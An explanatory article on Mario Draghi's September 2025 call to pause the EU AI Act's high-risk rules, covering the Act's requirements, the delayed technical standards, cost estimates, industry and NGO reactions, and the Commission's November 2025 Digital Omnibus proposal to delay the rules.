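# Mario Draghi's September 2025 call to pause the EU AI Act's high-risk rules

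## The high-risk rules and the calls for delay before September 2025

On 16 September 2025 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former prime minister of Italy, called on the European Union to pause the next stage of its artificial intelligence law, the rules for "high-risk" systems, until it better understood their drawbacks. Kroet and Genovese reported the call for Euronews in *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks*. In 2026 the EU passed a law postponing the rules, rather than pausing them indefinitely, to December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

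The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then made several changes, including a new chapter on general-purpose AI models such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but almost none of its obligations applied on that day.

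### Risk tiers and the two routes to high-risk status

The European Commission's online guide *AI Act* sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The Act bans practices in the highest level, such as social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. Companies may sell and use high-risk systems, the next level down, only if the systems meet set requirements. For limited-risk systems, the main duty is transparency. For example, a chatbot's users must know that they are dealing with a machine. Most AI falls into the lowest level and faces little or no new burden. General-purpose models have their own chapter, with duties that depend on a model's capabilities rather than on how a customer uses it.

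An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. Annex I of the Act lists existing EU safety laws on products such as medical devices, machinery, lifts and toys. A system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the relevant law requires an outside body to check the product before sale. Software that steers a surgical robot is an example.

The other route to high-risk status depends on use alone. Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A provider of one of these stand-alone systems may conclude that it is exempt because it only does a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, but must document that conclusion. Systems that profile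 people do not qualify for this exemption.

### What the rules ask of a CV-screening tool

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If a software company sells a supermarket chain a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates, the company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. The Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use, and the tool cannot be exempted because it profiles applicants. Under the text adopted in 2024, most of the duties fall on the software company.

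A company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants has to run a risk management process over the tool's whole life. It has to work out in advance how the ranking could hurt people, for instance by marking down applicants with career gaps, many of them mothers, then design the tool to reduce that risk and test it before sale. The training and test data have to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and the company has to check them for bias. Training the tool on ten years of hiring decisions from a firm that mostly hired men would be an obvious problem.

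The company must also write technical documentation detailed enough for an authority to judge the tool, and keep it for ten years. The tool must log its operation automatically. The company must give the supermarket instructions that state how accurate the tool is and where it tends to fail. To allow human oversight, the company must design the tool so that a recruiter can understand the ranking well enough to question it, and can override it or switch the tool off. The tool must also meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the company must have a quality management system that covers all these obligations.

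Before the first sale, the tool must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the requirements. The provider of an employment system does this assessment itself. The surgical software would go to a notified body, a testing organisation that a member state has authorised. The company then signs an EU declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. After the sale, the company must keep monitoring the tool and report serious incidents.

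The supermarket has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the tool, monitor its performance and keep the logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, and rejected applicants can in some cases ask for an explanation of the tool's role. Public bodies and some private deployers, such as banks that score borrowers, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using a system, but ordinary private employers do not have to.

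According to EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, national authorities enforce these duties and a European AI Board coordinates their work. A company that breaches the high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The original timetable and the missing standards

Lawmakers staggered the Act's start dates. Under the original wording in SpringLex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024), the prohibitions applied from 2 February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. The Act's general start date, 2 August 2026, covered stand-alone high-risk systems such as the CV tool. Product-embedded systems had until 2 August 2027. The August 2026 deadline mattered most for new systems, because those already on the market before then were mostly exempt from the high-risk rules unless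 their providers later changed the design significantly.

That timetable was based on the assumption that technical standards would be ready before the rules applied. The Act requires providers to use "sufficiently representative" data and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but it doesn't specify what those terms mean for, say, a tool that ranks supermarket cashiers. The EU usually fills such gaps with harmonised standards, which are technical documents that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request to turn legal requirements into procedures and tests. Following them is voluntary. But once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a system that conforms to the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement, and an authority that disagrees has to show why.

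A provider can still comply without standards, but it has to interpret the law itself and defend that interpretation if an authority challenges it, possibly in several countries. This is easier for a large company with a legal department than for a start-up. For some biometric systems, a provider that has no harmonised standard or official substitute to apply also cannot assess itself and must go to a notified body.

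In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the Commission asked the two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the high-risk standards by April 2025. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the bodies missed that deadline. In June 2025 the Commission updated the request and moved the deadline to August 2025, which the bodies also missed. Less than a year before the high-risk rules were due to apply, the makers of the CV tool still had no official standard for meeting their legal duty.

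Other parts were also late or unfinished. In June 2025 the Commission opened a consultation on how to classify high-risk systems and on the duties attached to them, which ran until 18 July. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some changes to the rules were under consideration. Kroet and Genovese reported that, as of mid-September, it was still unclear in most member states which authority would supervise companies.

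### Draghi's 2024 report

Draghi had been interested in the subject for a year by then. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had asked him for a report on Europe's economic prospects. The European Commission's official web page about the project, *The future of European competitiveness*, says she asked for his "personal vision". He delivered the report, also titled *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), twelve months later. Most of the long, two-part report has nothing to do with AI. It focuses mainly on weak productivity growth, which Draghi attributed to slow innovation, expensive energy and a single market that remains fragmented, among other causes.

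Draghi listed technology regulation among the barriers to innovation. He counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states. He argued that many of these laws dictate business practices in advance to avert risks that may never appear. In his view, large companies, which are often not European, can afford to comply, while young ones may decide not to operate in the EU. His example from the AI Act was the extra duties for general-purpose models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, not the high-risk rules.

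In a more careful passage on the Act, in the second part of *The future of European competitiveness*, Draghi called the ambitions of the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, "commendable", but thought their complexity and overlaps could hold back European AI developers. He saw an "unavoidable trade-off" between stronger safeguards before a product reaches the market and lighter rules that would encourage investment. His remedies were fairly modest. He wanted the member states to harmonise their AI sandboxes, which are supervised settings where companies can try out new systems. He also wanted simpler rules for small firms, fewer overlaps with the GDPR, and a fast, regular review of the main AI laws, perhaps every three years. The seven proposals in that chapter did not include a pause.

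Draghi was blunter in public. The Italian news agency ANSA (2024) reported in September 2024 that he had said of the EU's own legislation, "We are self-destructing, we are killing our companies".

Draghi could cite compliance costs under the GDPR, which had applied since 2018, of up to €500,000 for small and medium-sized firms, and a 26% fall in the data that EU companies stored, relative to comparable American ones. No such figures could exist for the AI Act, because it was less than six weeks old when the report came out and none of its obligations applied yet. His argument about the Act was a forecast, based partly on analogy with the GDPR, and a reader who thinks the two laws work differently has reason to discount it.

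It is also unclear how much regulation explains Europe's weak position in technology. Draghi's own figures suggest that funding matters too, since 61% of global funding for AI start-ups went to American companies and 6% to companies in the EU. He thought fragmented markets caused much of this gap, because firms that cannot grow across Europe need less capital. The legal scholar Anu Bradford went further in a 2024 paper, *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*. According to Marcelin (2025), in *Simplifying EU digital laws for competitiveness*, she observed that Europe had very little technology regulation before 2010, when companies such as Google and Meta started in America, so regulation can hardly have been the main reason Europe did not produce its own. This is a good argument about the past, but it leaves open whether a new law could make a weak position worse.

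### The calls for delay in summer 2025

The Commission made competitiveness a priority for its 2024–2029 term, in line with Draghi's recommendations, and by spring 2025 it was drafting packages to simplify EU law. One of the tools, known in Brussels as "stop the clock", was a short law that postpones obligations without changing them. The EU had just used it for rules on corporate sustainability. According to Pinsent Masons, Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, drafted proposals that included doing the same for the AI Act. In June the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, publicly demanded a freeze and warned that the rules put technological progress at risk.

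Kristersson's stand prompted Johannes Schildt, founder of the Swedish health company Kry, to draft a letter that close to 30 founders and investors signed. Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025) carried it on 30 June. The signatories wanted a pause until companies had legal clarity. According to MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025), they cited the delayed code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act's chapter on those models. Julia Elf, who works with Schildt on a new venture, repeated Draghi's point about size, saying that big companies could pay for lawyers but start-ups might leave. Alexandru Voica of the video company Synthesia feared that each member state would interpret the rules in its own way.

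Another letter followed on 3 July. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business group led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst, asked von der Leyen and three other commissioners for a two-year "clock-stop". It would cover both the general-purpose rules, then a month away, and the high-risk rules due in August 2026. The heads of Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral were among those who signed. The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) reported 46 signatories, and the initiative has since extended the list to 58.

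The executives gave two reasons for a delay, and each supports a different policy. One was that guidelines and standards were not ready, so companies needed time for "reasonable implementation". A delay for that reason could end when the standards arrive. The other was that EU rules were "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex", and the executives wanted the Commission to use the two years to rewrite them. They cited Draghi's report in support. They did not estimate compliance costs or name any product that the rules had kept off the market, although they said they had detailed proposals to share. The first reason was easy to check because of the missed deadlines, but the second rested on the signatories' word. Their word carries some weight because they run the companies in question, though they also stood to gain from lighter rules.

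Within a week, opponents rejected any delay in the *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) from EDRi, a digital rights network. The group, which EDRi counted as 52 experts, academics and organisations, worried that a campaign for "simplification" would remove protections that people had fought for. They saw no credible evidence that deregulation was necessary or would work.

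The Commission publicly rejected a delay that summer but left room for one. IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reports that on 4 July its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters "there is no stop the clock" and also ruled out a grace period or a pause. Yet Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, had already said she would decide by the end of August whether to postpone if the standards and guidelines were not ready in time, according to RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act*. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* also qualified the refusal of a general grace period in its headline with the words "at this stage".

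The general-purpose rules took effect on 2 August as scheduled, although the executives had asked for them to be delayed along with the high-risk rules. That left the high-risk rules as the obvious candidate for a delay. President Trump added to the pressure by threatening extra tariffs on countries whose laws targeted American technology companies. By mid-September Virkkunen had announced a "digital omnibus" for December, a package of amendments to the EU's technology laws, including the AI Act.

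## What Draghi said on 16 September 2025, and the evidence for it

Draghi made the call in Brussels, at a conference marking a year since his competitiveness report. Most of his speech dealt with trade, energy prices, defence and public investment. The full text, *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025), has only six sentences on the AI Act. These are in a section on technology, where he asked for more ambition in helping young companies grow across borders, in regulation, and in using AI in industry.

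### The six sentences on the AI Act

Draghi began the passage on regulation with the GDPR, which he wanted the EU to simplify radically, and then called the AI Act "another source of uncertainty". He had few complaints about the parts already in force, saying that the first rules, including the bans, had "landed without major complications" and that codes of practice and Commission guidelines had made developers' responsibilities clearer. This was a change from his 2024 report, where his example of a burdensome AI rule came from the chapter on general-purpose models.

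He objected to the next stage, the high-risk rules. He said that they "must be proportionate and support innovation and development", and that the EU should pause them "until we better understand the drawbacks". His examples were critical infrastructure and health. Critical infrastructure is an Annex III use, and much medical AI falls under the product laws in Annex I, so he presumably meant both kinds of high-risk system.

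In the last of the six sentences, Draghi asked for more than a delay, which would change only the compliance date. He wanted authorities to rely in general on ex post assessment, which means looking at what AI does and what harm it causes once it is in use. Under the Act, the maker of the CV-screening tool must test it, document it and complete a conformity assessment before the first sale. If enforcement relied on ex post assessment alone, the company could sell the tool straight away, and an authority would step in only if the tool turned out to treat some applicants unfairly. The Act already provides for monitoring and penalties after sale, so applying Draghi's principle would mean rewriting the law to remove or reduce the checks before sale.

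This approach would spare makers of harmless systems the cost of proving them harmless, but it depends on somebody noticing the harm that other systems do. The European Commission conceded in its 2021 impact assessment for the Act that representative evidence of harm from AI was scarce, partly because nobody had good ways to monitor it. A rejected job applicant, for example, rarely learns how the software ranked her. The logs and documentation that the Act requires in advance would help an authority find out. The Commission considered relying only on checks after sale, but chose to combine them with checks before sale.

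It is also unclear how far Draghi wanted to take the idea. He spoke of judging "models" by their capabilities, but the high-risk rules cover systems and depend on how those systems are used. He may have been describing a general direction for the Act rather than a replacement for the conformity assessment.

### The forecast behind the call

Draghi gave no estimate of what the high-risk rules would cost, no end date for the pause and no test for deciding when the EU understood the drawbacks well enough. He didn't mention the missing technical standards either. In *Five takeaways for tech from Draghi's speech*, Markeviciute (2025) noted that he also left out several proposals on EU lawmaking from his 2024 report. One was a single method for measuring the cost of new legislation, which would have been a natural way to study the drawbacks.

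Draghi's claim about uncertainty has reasonable support. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), published two months after the speech, summarises several consultations. In one, companies developing AI most often named the lack of standards and guidance as their main obstacle to applying the Act (62 replies), followed by doubt about which rules covered them (52 replies). These companies chose to respond, so their replies don't show how common the problem is, but some companies clearly did face the uncertainty Draghi described.

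Evidence for the rest is harder to find. Draghi's argument suggests that the high-risk rules would slow down European AI, although he did not say so, because a pause makes little sense unless the rules are likely to do some damage. A testable version of that forecast might be that, once the rules apply, European companies will launch and use fewer high-risk systems than they would have without the rules.

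Testing the forecast requires a comparison, because nobody can observe Europe without the rules. One could track hiring tools, which are high-risk, and office software that is not, before and after the rules start to apply, in both the EU and a country without similar rules. If hiring tools fell behind office software only in the EU, that would support the forecast. Total AI use would be a poor measure, because the Commission expected only 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk.

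This test cannot be carried out during a pause. Companies can estimate their costs in advance, and supervised trials can reveal practical problems, but nobody can count the products a rule has driven off the market until the rule applies. If "understanding the drawbacks" required that kind of evidence, the condition for ending the pause could never be met.

Even a clear fall in high-risk products would not prove that the rules were a mistake. The European Commission acknowledged in 2021 that providers might move investment towards applications outside the rules. It gave the example of recruitment software that is profitable only if its maker doesn't have to stop it from discriminating against women. The EU knowingly accepted that it might lose such products.

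### The figures on models, adoption and data

Draghi argued that Europe was behind, saying that the United States had produced 40 large foundation models in the previous year, China 15 and the EU three. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. He named no source, but the numbers match Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, which counted "notable" models and gave three for Europe as a whole. The gap is real, but it is very weak evidence about the high-risk rules, because none of the Act's obligations applied in 2024 and foundation models fall mainly under the general-purpose chapter, which Draghi had just described as fairly clear. He also mentioned other obstacles, such as small funds for growing companies and industrial electricity prices more than twice as high as in America.

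Draghi put the use of AI among small and medium-sized firms at 13% to 21%, and at around 10% in manufacturing. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, reports similar figures, with 13.5% of firms with at least ten employees using AI in 2024 and 20% in 2025. Among large firms, the 2024 figure was 41%. So adoption was low but growing quickly while the high-risk rules had yet to apply. This is weak evidence against the idea that the prospect of the rules was deterring companies from using AI in general, though most of the growth probably came from uses that the rules don't cover.

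Draghi said research had found that the GDPR raised the cost of data by about 20% for EU firms compared with American ones. This was the only figure in the speech that measured a regulation's effect, and it does not concern the AI Act. It comes from Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*. They used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare how EU and American firms changed their behaviour after the GDPR took effect. They also found the 26% fall in stored data that Draghi had cited in his 2024 report, and a 15% fall in EU firms' data processing relative to similar American firms.

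The researchers did not see what firms paid for compliance, so they estimated the 20% using a model in which firms combine data and computing power to produce information. They calculated how much more expensive data must have become to explain the cuts. The work is careful and shows that an EU technology law can impose a substantial cost. But the 20% can't be applied to the high-risk rules, because they cover a small share of AI systems and mostly require testing and paperwork, while the GDPR covers almost every company that handles personal data.

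### What the rules would cost a company

Estimates for the AI Act itself existed, but Draghi used none of them. The most detailed is in the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. They assumed that an average AI system cost €170,000 to develop. For each requirement, they listed the tasks, estimated the working time, priced it at €32 an hour and added the cost of extra staff and outside services. The total was €29,277 a year, or 17% of the system's value. Most experts at a workshop thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists.

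The European Commission used the same figures in its impact assessment but estimated a much lower cost. It left out accuracy and robustness (€10,733), because a competent company would test its product anyway, and human oversight (€7,764), because that cost falls on the deployer. That left roughly €10,000. The Commission assumed that companies would already do about a third of the remaining work in the normal course of business, so the extra cost came to €6,000–7,000 per system. If a notified body had to review the documentation, that would add €3,000–7,500.

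These amounts do not include the quality management system, the set of internal procedures that every provider of a high-risk system must have. The supporting study priced this separately, relying heavily on one expert in medical software at Philips. For a company with 100 employees and no such system, setting it up and having one product assessed would cost €193,000–330,050, followed by €71,400 a year. The Commission left this cost out of its totals. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said that including it would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had a quality management system. That is a fair assumption about makers of medical devices, but a young company selling hiring software may well not have one.

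The difference matters a lot for the CV-screening tool. Suppose its maker has 50 employees and spent €170,000 developing it. The table applies the study's method for smaller firms and leaves out fees for outside audits and reviews, because the provider of a hiring tool does the assessment itself.

| Cost to the maker of the CV tool | No quality management system yet | System already in place |
|---|---|---|
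| Meeting the requirements, per AI system | €6,000–21,500 | €6,000–21,500 |
| Setting up or upgrading company procedures, once | €86,000–146,000 | about €29,000 |
| Staff to maintain the procedures, per year | €62,400 | little or no extra cost |

The lower figure in the first row is the Commission's, and the higher one assumes the company was not already doing any of the required work, including accuracy testing. The second row includes an information security system, which the study predicted would become normal practice. A company starting from nothing would therefore pay roughly €154,000–230,000 in the first year, which could be more than it spent developing the tool. A second tool would add only the cost in the first row. An established company with its procedures in place would pay perhaps a quarter as much for its first tool. This supports Draghi's earlier point that compliance is harder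 for small firms, although the estimate is rough and the Act lets firms with fewer than ten employees use a simplified system.

Both sides of the debate in 2021 picked the numbers that suited them. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank linked to ITIF, claimed that the Act would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years, and a small or medium-sized firm up to €400,000. CEPS, which had co-written the supporting study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the Center had probably applied the 17% to all AI investment, when only about a tenth of systems would be high-risk and many companies already did some of the work. The study estimated the cost for high-risk systems at €347–726 million in 2025, excluding conformity assessment. CEPS was right about the €31 billion. But it accepted that the cost of a new quality management system was "relevant",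 especially for small firms, and the €400,000 was roughly the study's upper figure for setting one up and running it for a year.

Haataja and Bryson (2021) noted in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* that the Commission had excluded some costs that its supporting study counted, so people should treat the two documents as separate sources. Much of the public argument came from confusing them.

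An industry estimate from 2025 was even higher. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece critical of the Act, cites a German AI Association study that put the annual cost at €300,000. But more than €200,000 of that was for certification, which most stand-alone systems don't need.

In the staff working document of November 2025, the Commission said that no reliable calculation of compliance costs existed, because most of the Act did not yet apply, and repeated the earlier figure of about €10,000 per system. But it now estimated that costs would be 34% higher if companies had to comply without harmonised standards. That would raise the cost for the CV tool from €10,000 to €13,400.

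The evidence for the 34% figure is weak. On the day of Draghi's speech, the European Commission opened a two-week survey of companies that had promised to follow parts of the Act early, and it received 44 responses. Of those who answered the question about standards, a fifth expected their costs to rise by at least 80%, another 40% expected a rise of between 20% and 80%, and the remaining 40% gave no figure. The average is 34% only if the last group is counted as expecting no increase. Without that group, it would be about 57%. On the other hand, companies that want a delay have a reason to guess high.

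This revision supports waiting to apply the rules until the standards are ready, which is a narrower case than Draghi's. It doesn't show that the rules would be too expensive after that.

### The argument that rules help adoption

Compliance costs also need to be compared with the Act's possible benefits. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* points out that the EU's supporting study counted what companies would spend, but not how the rules might affect consumers' trust. The Commission's main economic argument for the Act was that the rules would increase that trust. A supermarket may be more willing to buy a CV tool if the maker has tested it for bias and an authority can hold the maker to account. A single EU law should also be cheaper to follow than a different one in each member state. The Commission thought small providers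 would gain most, because customers don't know them and they can't afford lawyers in several countries.

The argument is sensible, but the Commission did not measure the effect. In its impact assessment, it wrote that the overall result depends on whether the extra demand outweighs the extra cost, and gave no estimate of that demand. The nearest it came to hard evidence was a study of a regulatory sandbox in finance, where companies that joined raised on average 15% more capital over the next two years. That increase may have come from the free advice a sandbox offers, or from investors favouring companies that the regulator had chosen.

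Researchers have not settled the question since. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, cites Väyrynen and colleagues, who argue that the Act sets "guardrails, not barriers" and could make companies more confident about innovating. It also cites Holst and colleagues, who find that some of the transparency requirements may hold innovation back and want clearer legal definitions. Their objection points to a weakness in the Commission's argument as things stood in September 2025. Rules can give companies certainty only if companies know what the rules require, and without standards the maker of the CV tool would have had to pay for compliance without knowing whether it had complied.

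## The reaction and the Commission's proposal, September 2025 to February 2026

Six days after Draghi spoke, Yvo Volman, the Commission's director for data, told the European Parliament's civil liberties committee that there would be no "overall moratorium" on the AI Act. *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported this as a refusal of the recent calls for a pause, including Draghi's. But Draghi had asked only for a pause of the high-risk rules, and Volman was much less clear about those. When asked about a partial pause, he said only that the Commission was focusing on helping companies make the rules work, according to IAPP's *European Commission outlines digital simplification plans at LIBE meeting*. Politico reported at the time that the Commission was considering pausing the high-risk rules for six or 12 months.

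### Reactions to the speech

The commissioners did not all agree. Bertuzzi (2025) reported on 23 September, in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*, that Virkkunen wanted to keep the original timetable but said the standards had to be ready in time. Her condition left room for a delay, since the standards bodies had already missed two deadlines.

Teresa Ribera, the commissioner in charge of competition, was firmer. On 30 September she said she did not support "stopping the clock" or backtracking on EU laws. CADE Project's *European competition chief says she does not support ‘stop-the-clock’ moves* describes her defence of the AI Act as a response to Draghi. She pointed to publishers and artists who complain that AI summaries use their work without credit and cost them income. Their complaint is serious, but it has little to do with high-risk systems such as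 hiring tools, so it doesn't answer Draghi's point.

At the hearing with Volman, some members of the European Parliament doubted that it made sense to simplify a law that the EU had barely begun to implement. The German member Birgit Sippel criticised the Commission for often proposing laws without an impact assessment (a study of their likely effects) and then having to repair them. Volman replied that the Commission had learned from its earlier work.

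Several national governments had taken a position before the speech. In early July, Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025) mentioned pressure for a pause from several EU countries, and the Swedish prime minister had publicly demanded one. The Council discussed ways to simplify the Act on 23 September. On 23 October, the heads of government asked the Commission to "swiftly bring forward further ambitious simplification packages", including one for digital laws.

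The Commission's consultation on digital simplification opened on the day of the speech, closed on 14 October and received 513 responses. According to Niestadt, several business representatives wanted a new timetable for the high-risk rules, while non-governmental organisations and citizens disputed the need for one. Small and medium-sized firms asked for guidance, support tools and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law, so a pause seems to have mattered less to them than to the founders who had signed the June letter.

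Other reactions concerned the speech as a whole and do not count as support for pausing the AI Act. Simone Tagliapietra of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, told Kroet and Genovese that Draghi's message was that Europe must change its economic model or "perish". He hoped Draghi would repeat it to the national leaders in the European Council, where he saw the main obstacles. Il Sole 24 Ore's *European Union, von der Leyen* quotes von der Leyen as calling the competitiveness mission "unfinished" at the same conference, but she spoke before Draghi and was not replying to him.

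### Whether the speech influenced the Commission

The Commission was already considering a pause before Draghi called for one in September, although the order of events makes it look as if he changed its mind. It had ruled out a pause in July, and it proposed a delay in November. On 3 September Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU decision on pausing parts of AI Act pushed back*, reported that the Commission had put off deciding whether to propose an enforcement pause, because its AI strategy for industry and the national supervisory authorities were behind schedule. The Commission expected political guidance from the member states on 23 September, and a meeting of the European AI Board had moved from 18 September to 24 October.

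The consultation that opened on 16 September was not a response to the speech either. In a progress report on Virkkunen's work from January to July, the European Commission wrote that her staff had been preparing the digital package since the start of the year and that it would include "targeted adjustments" to the AI Act. The Commission finished that report in September, so it might have described the earlier plans with hindsight. The dates of the other consultations are better evidence. Three, which drew 718 responses, ran between April and July, and a separate one for small firms began on 4 September.

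The Commission did credit Draghi with a part in the wider campaign to simplify EU law. In the introduction to its staff working document, it cited his 2024 report and a report on the single market by Enrico Letta, another former Italian prime minister, as evidence that accumulated rules had sometimes harmed competitiveness. It also cited three sets of European Council conclusions from 2025, but not Draghi's speech. Two days after publishing the proposal, it presented the package to the member states in slides titled *Digital Omnibus* (2025), which listed the Commission's new mandate and the October conclusions as the political background.

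The Commission gave practical reasons for the delay itself, mainly that the standards were not ready and member states had been late to designate national authorities. Draghi had not mentioned the standards.

None of this rules out some influence, since officials rarely record political pressure in a legal proposal. On the day of the speech, Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *Draghi calls for pausing EU AI Act, ‘radical simplification’ of GDPR* that it "adds weight" to the talks on a delay, which seems about right. Von der Leyen had chosen Draghi to advise on competitiveness, so his support probably made a delay easier to defend. But the Commission would probably have proposed one anyway, because the standards were late.

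### The conditional timetable

The Commission published the Digital Omnibus on AI, officially COM(2025) 836, on 19 November 2025. It proposed that the high-risk rules start only once companies had the tools to comply, but no later than a fixed date.

Under the proposal, the Commission would first issue a decision confirming that enough support for compliance was available. That support could include harmonised standards, the Commission's own guidelines, or common specifications, which are technical requirements the Commission can adopt when suitable standards are missing. The rules would apply to stand-alone systems six months after the decision and to product-embedded systems 12 months after it. If the Commission issued no decision, or issued it too late, the rules would apply on the latest dates anyway.

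| Situation | Stand-alone systems | Product-embedded systems |
|---|---|---|
| Original timetable | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Commission confirms on 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
| No confirmation | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

For stand-alone systems, a confirmation would make the rules apply earlier only if it came before 2 June 2027, because after that the six months would run past the latest date. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025) told companies they would have "up to 16 months", the time between the original and latest dates for stand-alone systems.

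The maker of the CV-screening tool would gain time, and perhaps standards to follow, but it would not know its deadline until the Commission issued its decision. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė (2026), in *A Digital Omnibus*, a study for the European Parliament, thought that a start date based on readiness might suit the circumstances better, but could complicate planning if the trigger was not transparent and predictable. The trigger was vague, because the proposal named the kinds of compliance tools that might count without saying which were essential. The Commission could perhaps have decided that guidelines were enough. The latest possible start dates could also arrive before the standards did, leaving companies with the same problem as in 2026.

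The delay would also have a lasting effect on some systems, because the Act mostly exempts those already on the market when the rules start. The proposal clarified that once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling the same type and model as long as it does not significantly change the design. If the rules started on 2 December 2027 and the company first sold its CV tool that November, it could keep selling that version to new customers for years without a conformity assessment. Under the original timetable, it would have had to launch the tool before August 2026. Frequent software changes would limit the effect, but how much depends on what counts as a significant change.

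### The other changes and the claimed savings

The proposal kept almost all the requirements for high-risk systems, including the checks before sale. Its other main changes were:

- All small and medium-sized firms could use a simplified quality management system, which the Act allowed only for firms with fewer than ten employees. Somewhat larger firms, with up to 750 employees, could use simplified technical documentation.
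- Companies would lose their duty to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. The Commission and the member states would encourage such training instead.
- A provider that considers its Annex III system exempt from the high-risk rules would no longer have to register it in the EU database, but would still have to document its reasons.
- The Commission's AI Office would supervise systems built on the same provider's general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines.
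- Providers and deployers of any AI system could, with safeguards, process sensitive personal data such as ethnicity or health to find and correct bias.
- The AI Office would set up an EU-level sandbox from 2028, and makers of product-embedded systems would have more freedom to test them in real-world conditions.
- Providers of generative AI already on the market before 2 August 2026 would have until 2 February 2027 to mark its output as artificial in a machine-readable way.

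The change to quality management could matter a lot to the maker of the CV tool, because setting up a quality management system was its largest expected cost. The Commission thought about 7,000 more companies could benefit. But it still had to write guidelines on what a simplified system would contain, and it gave no estimate of the savings.

The Commission estimated that the changes it could price would together save businesses up to €429.5 million a year. More than half of that, €222.75 million, would come from dropping the AI training duty, which applies to companies whether or not their systems are high-risk. It reached this figure by assuming that about 222,750 companies use AI and that each would otherwise spend an extra €1,000 a year.

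The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save €68–204 million a year. It started with its 2021 estimate that the duties would cost providers of high-risk systems €100–500 million a year in total, added €100 million for verification, and took 34% of the sum because it expected costs to rise by that much without harmonised standards. Using the survey average of about 57%, which excludes companies that gave no figure, would raise the saving to roughly €114–342 million.

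Even if the percentage is right, the saving lasts only until the standards arrive, and if the rules take effect without them, companies will still have to pay the extra cost. The calculation also leaves out any harm to people such as job applicants, who would wait longer for the Act's protection.

### The missing impact assessment

The Commission published these estimates without a separate impact assessment. It argued that the amendments were "technical in nature" and that there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. Niestadt noted that not all stakeholders accepted this, and that the Commission's own rules call for an assessment if a proposal is likely to have a major impact or if there is a choice between policy options. Five days before Draghi's speech, Parliament had also asked for impact assessments of all legislative proposals.

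The claim that there were no options to compare is hard to accept, because the Commission could have compared a conditional delay with a fixed one, or a short delay with a long one. Business groups soon asked for such alternatives. Lack of time would have been a better excuse, since the rules were due to apply in less than nine months, but the Commission did not use it when explaining the decision. A full assessment would also have let the Commission study the drawbacks that Draghi wanted the EU to understand. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė recommended that Parliament ask for a clearer justification and evidence base for each major amendment.

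### Positions on the proposal

Business groups generally welcomed the delay but disagreed on how it should work. SMEunited, which represents small and medium-sized firms, wanted the start date to depend on standards and official guidance. The telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA asked for a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, preferred fixed deadlines at the latest dates in the proposal, whether or not the standards were ready. The groups probably disagreed partly because large companies find it easier to comply without standards.

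DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, argued that delay without reform was not enough. Its call for reform went further than asking to wait for standards, and resembled the executives' complaint in July that EU rules overlapped. If two laws require the same paperwork from a manufacturer, postponing one doesn't remove the duplication.

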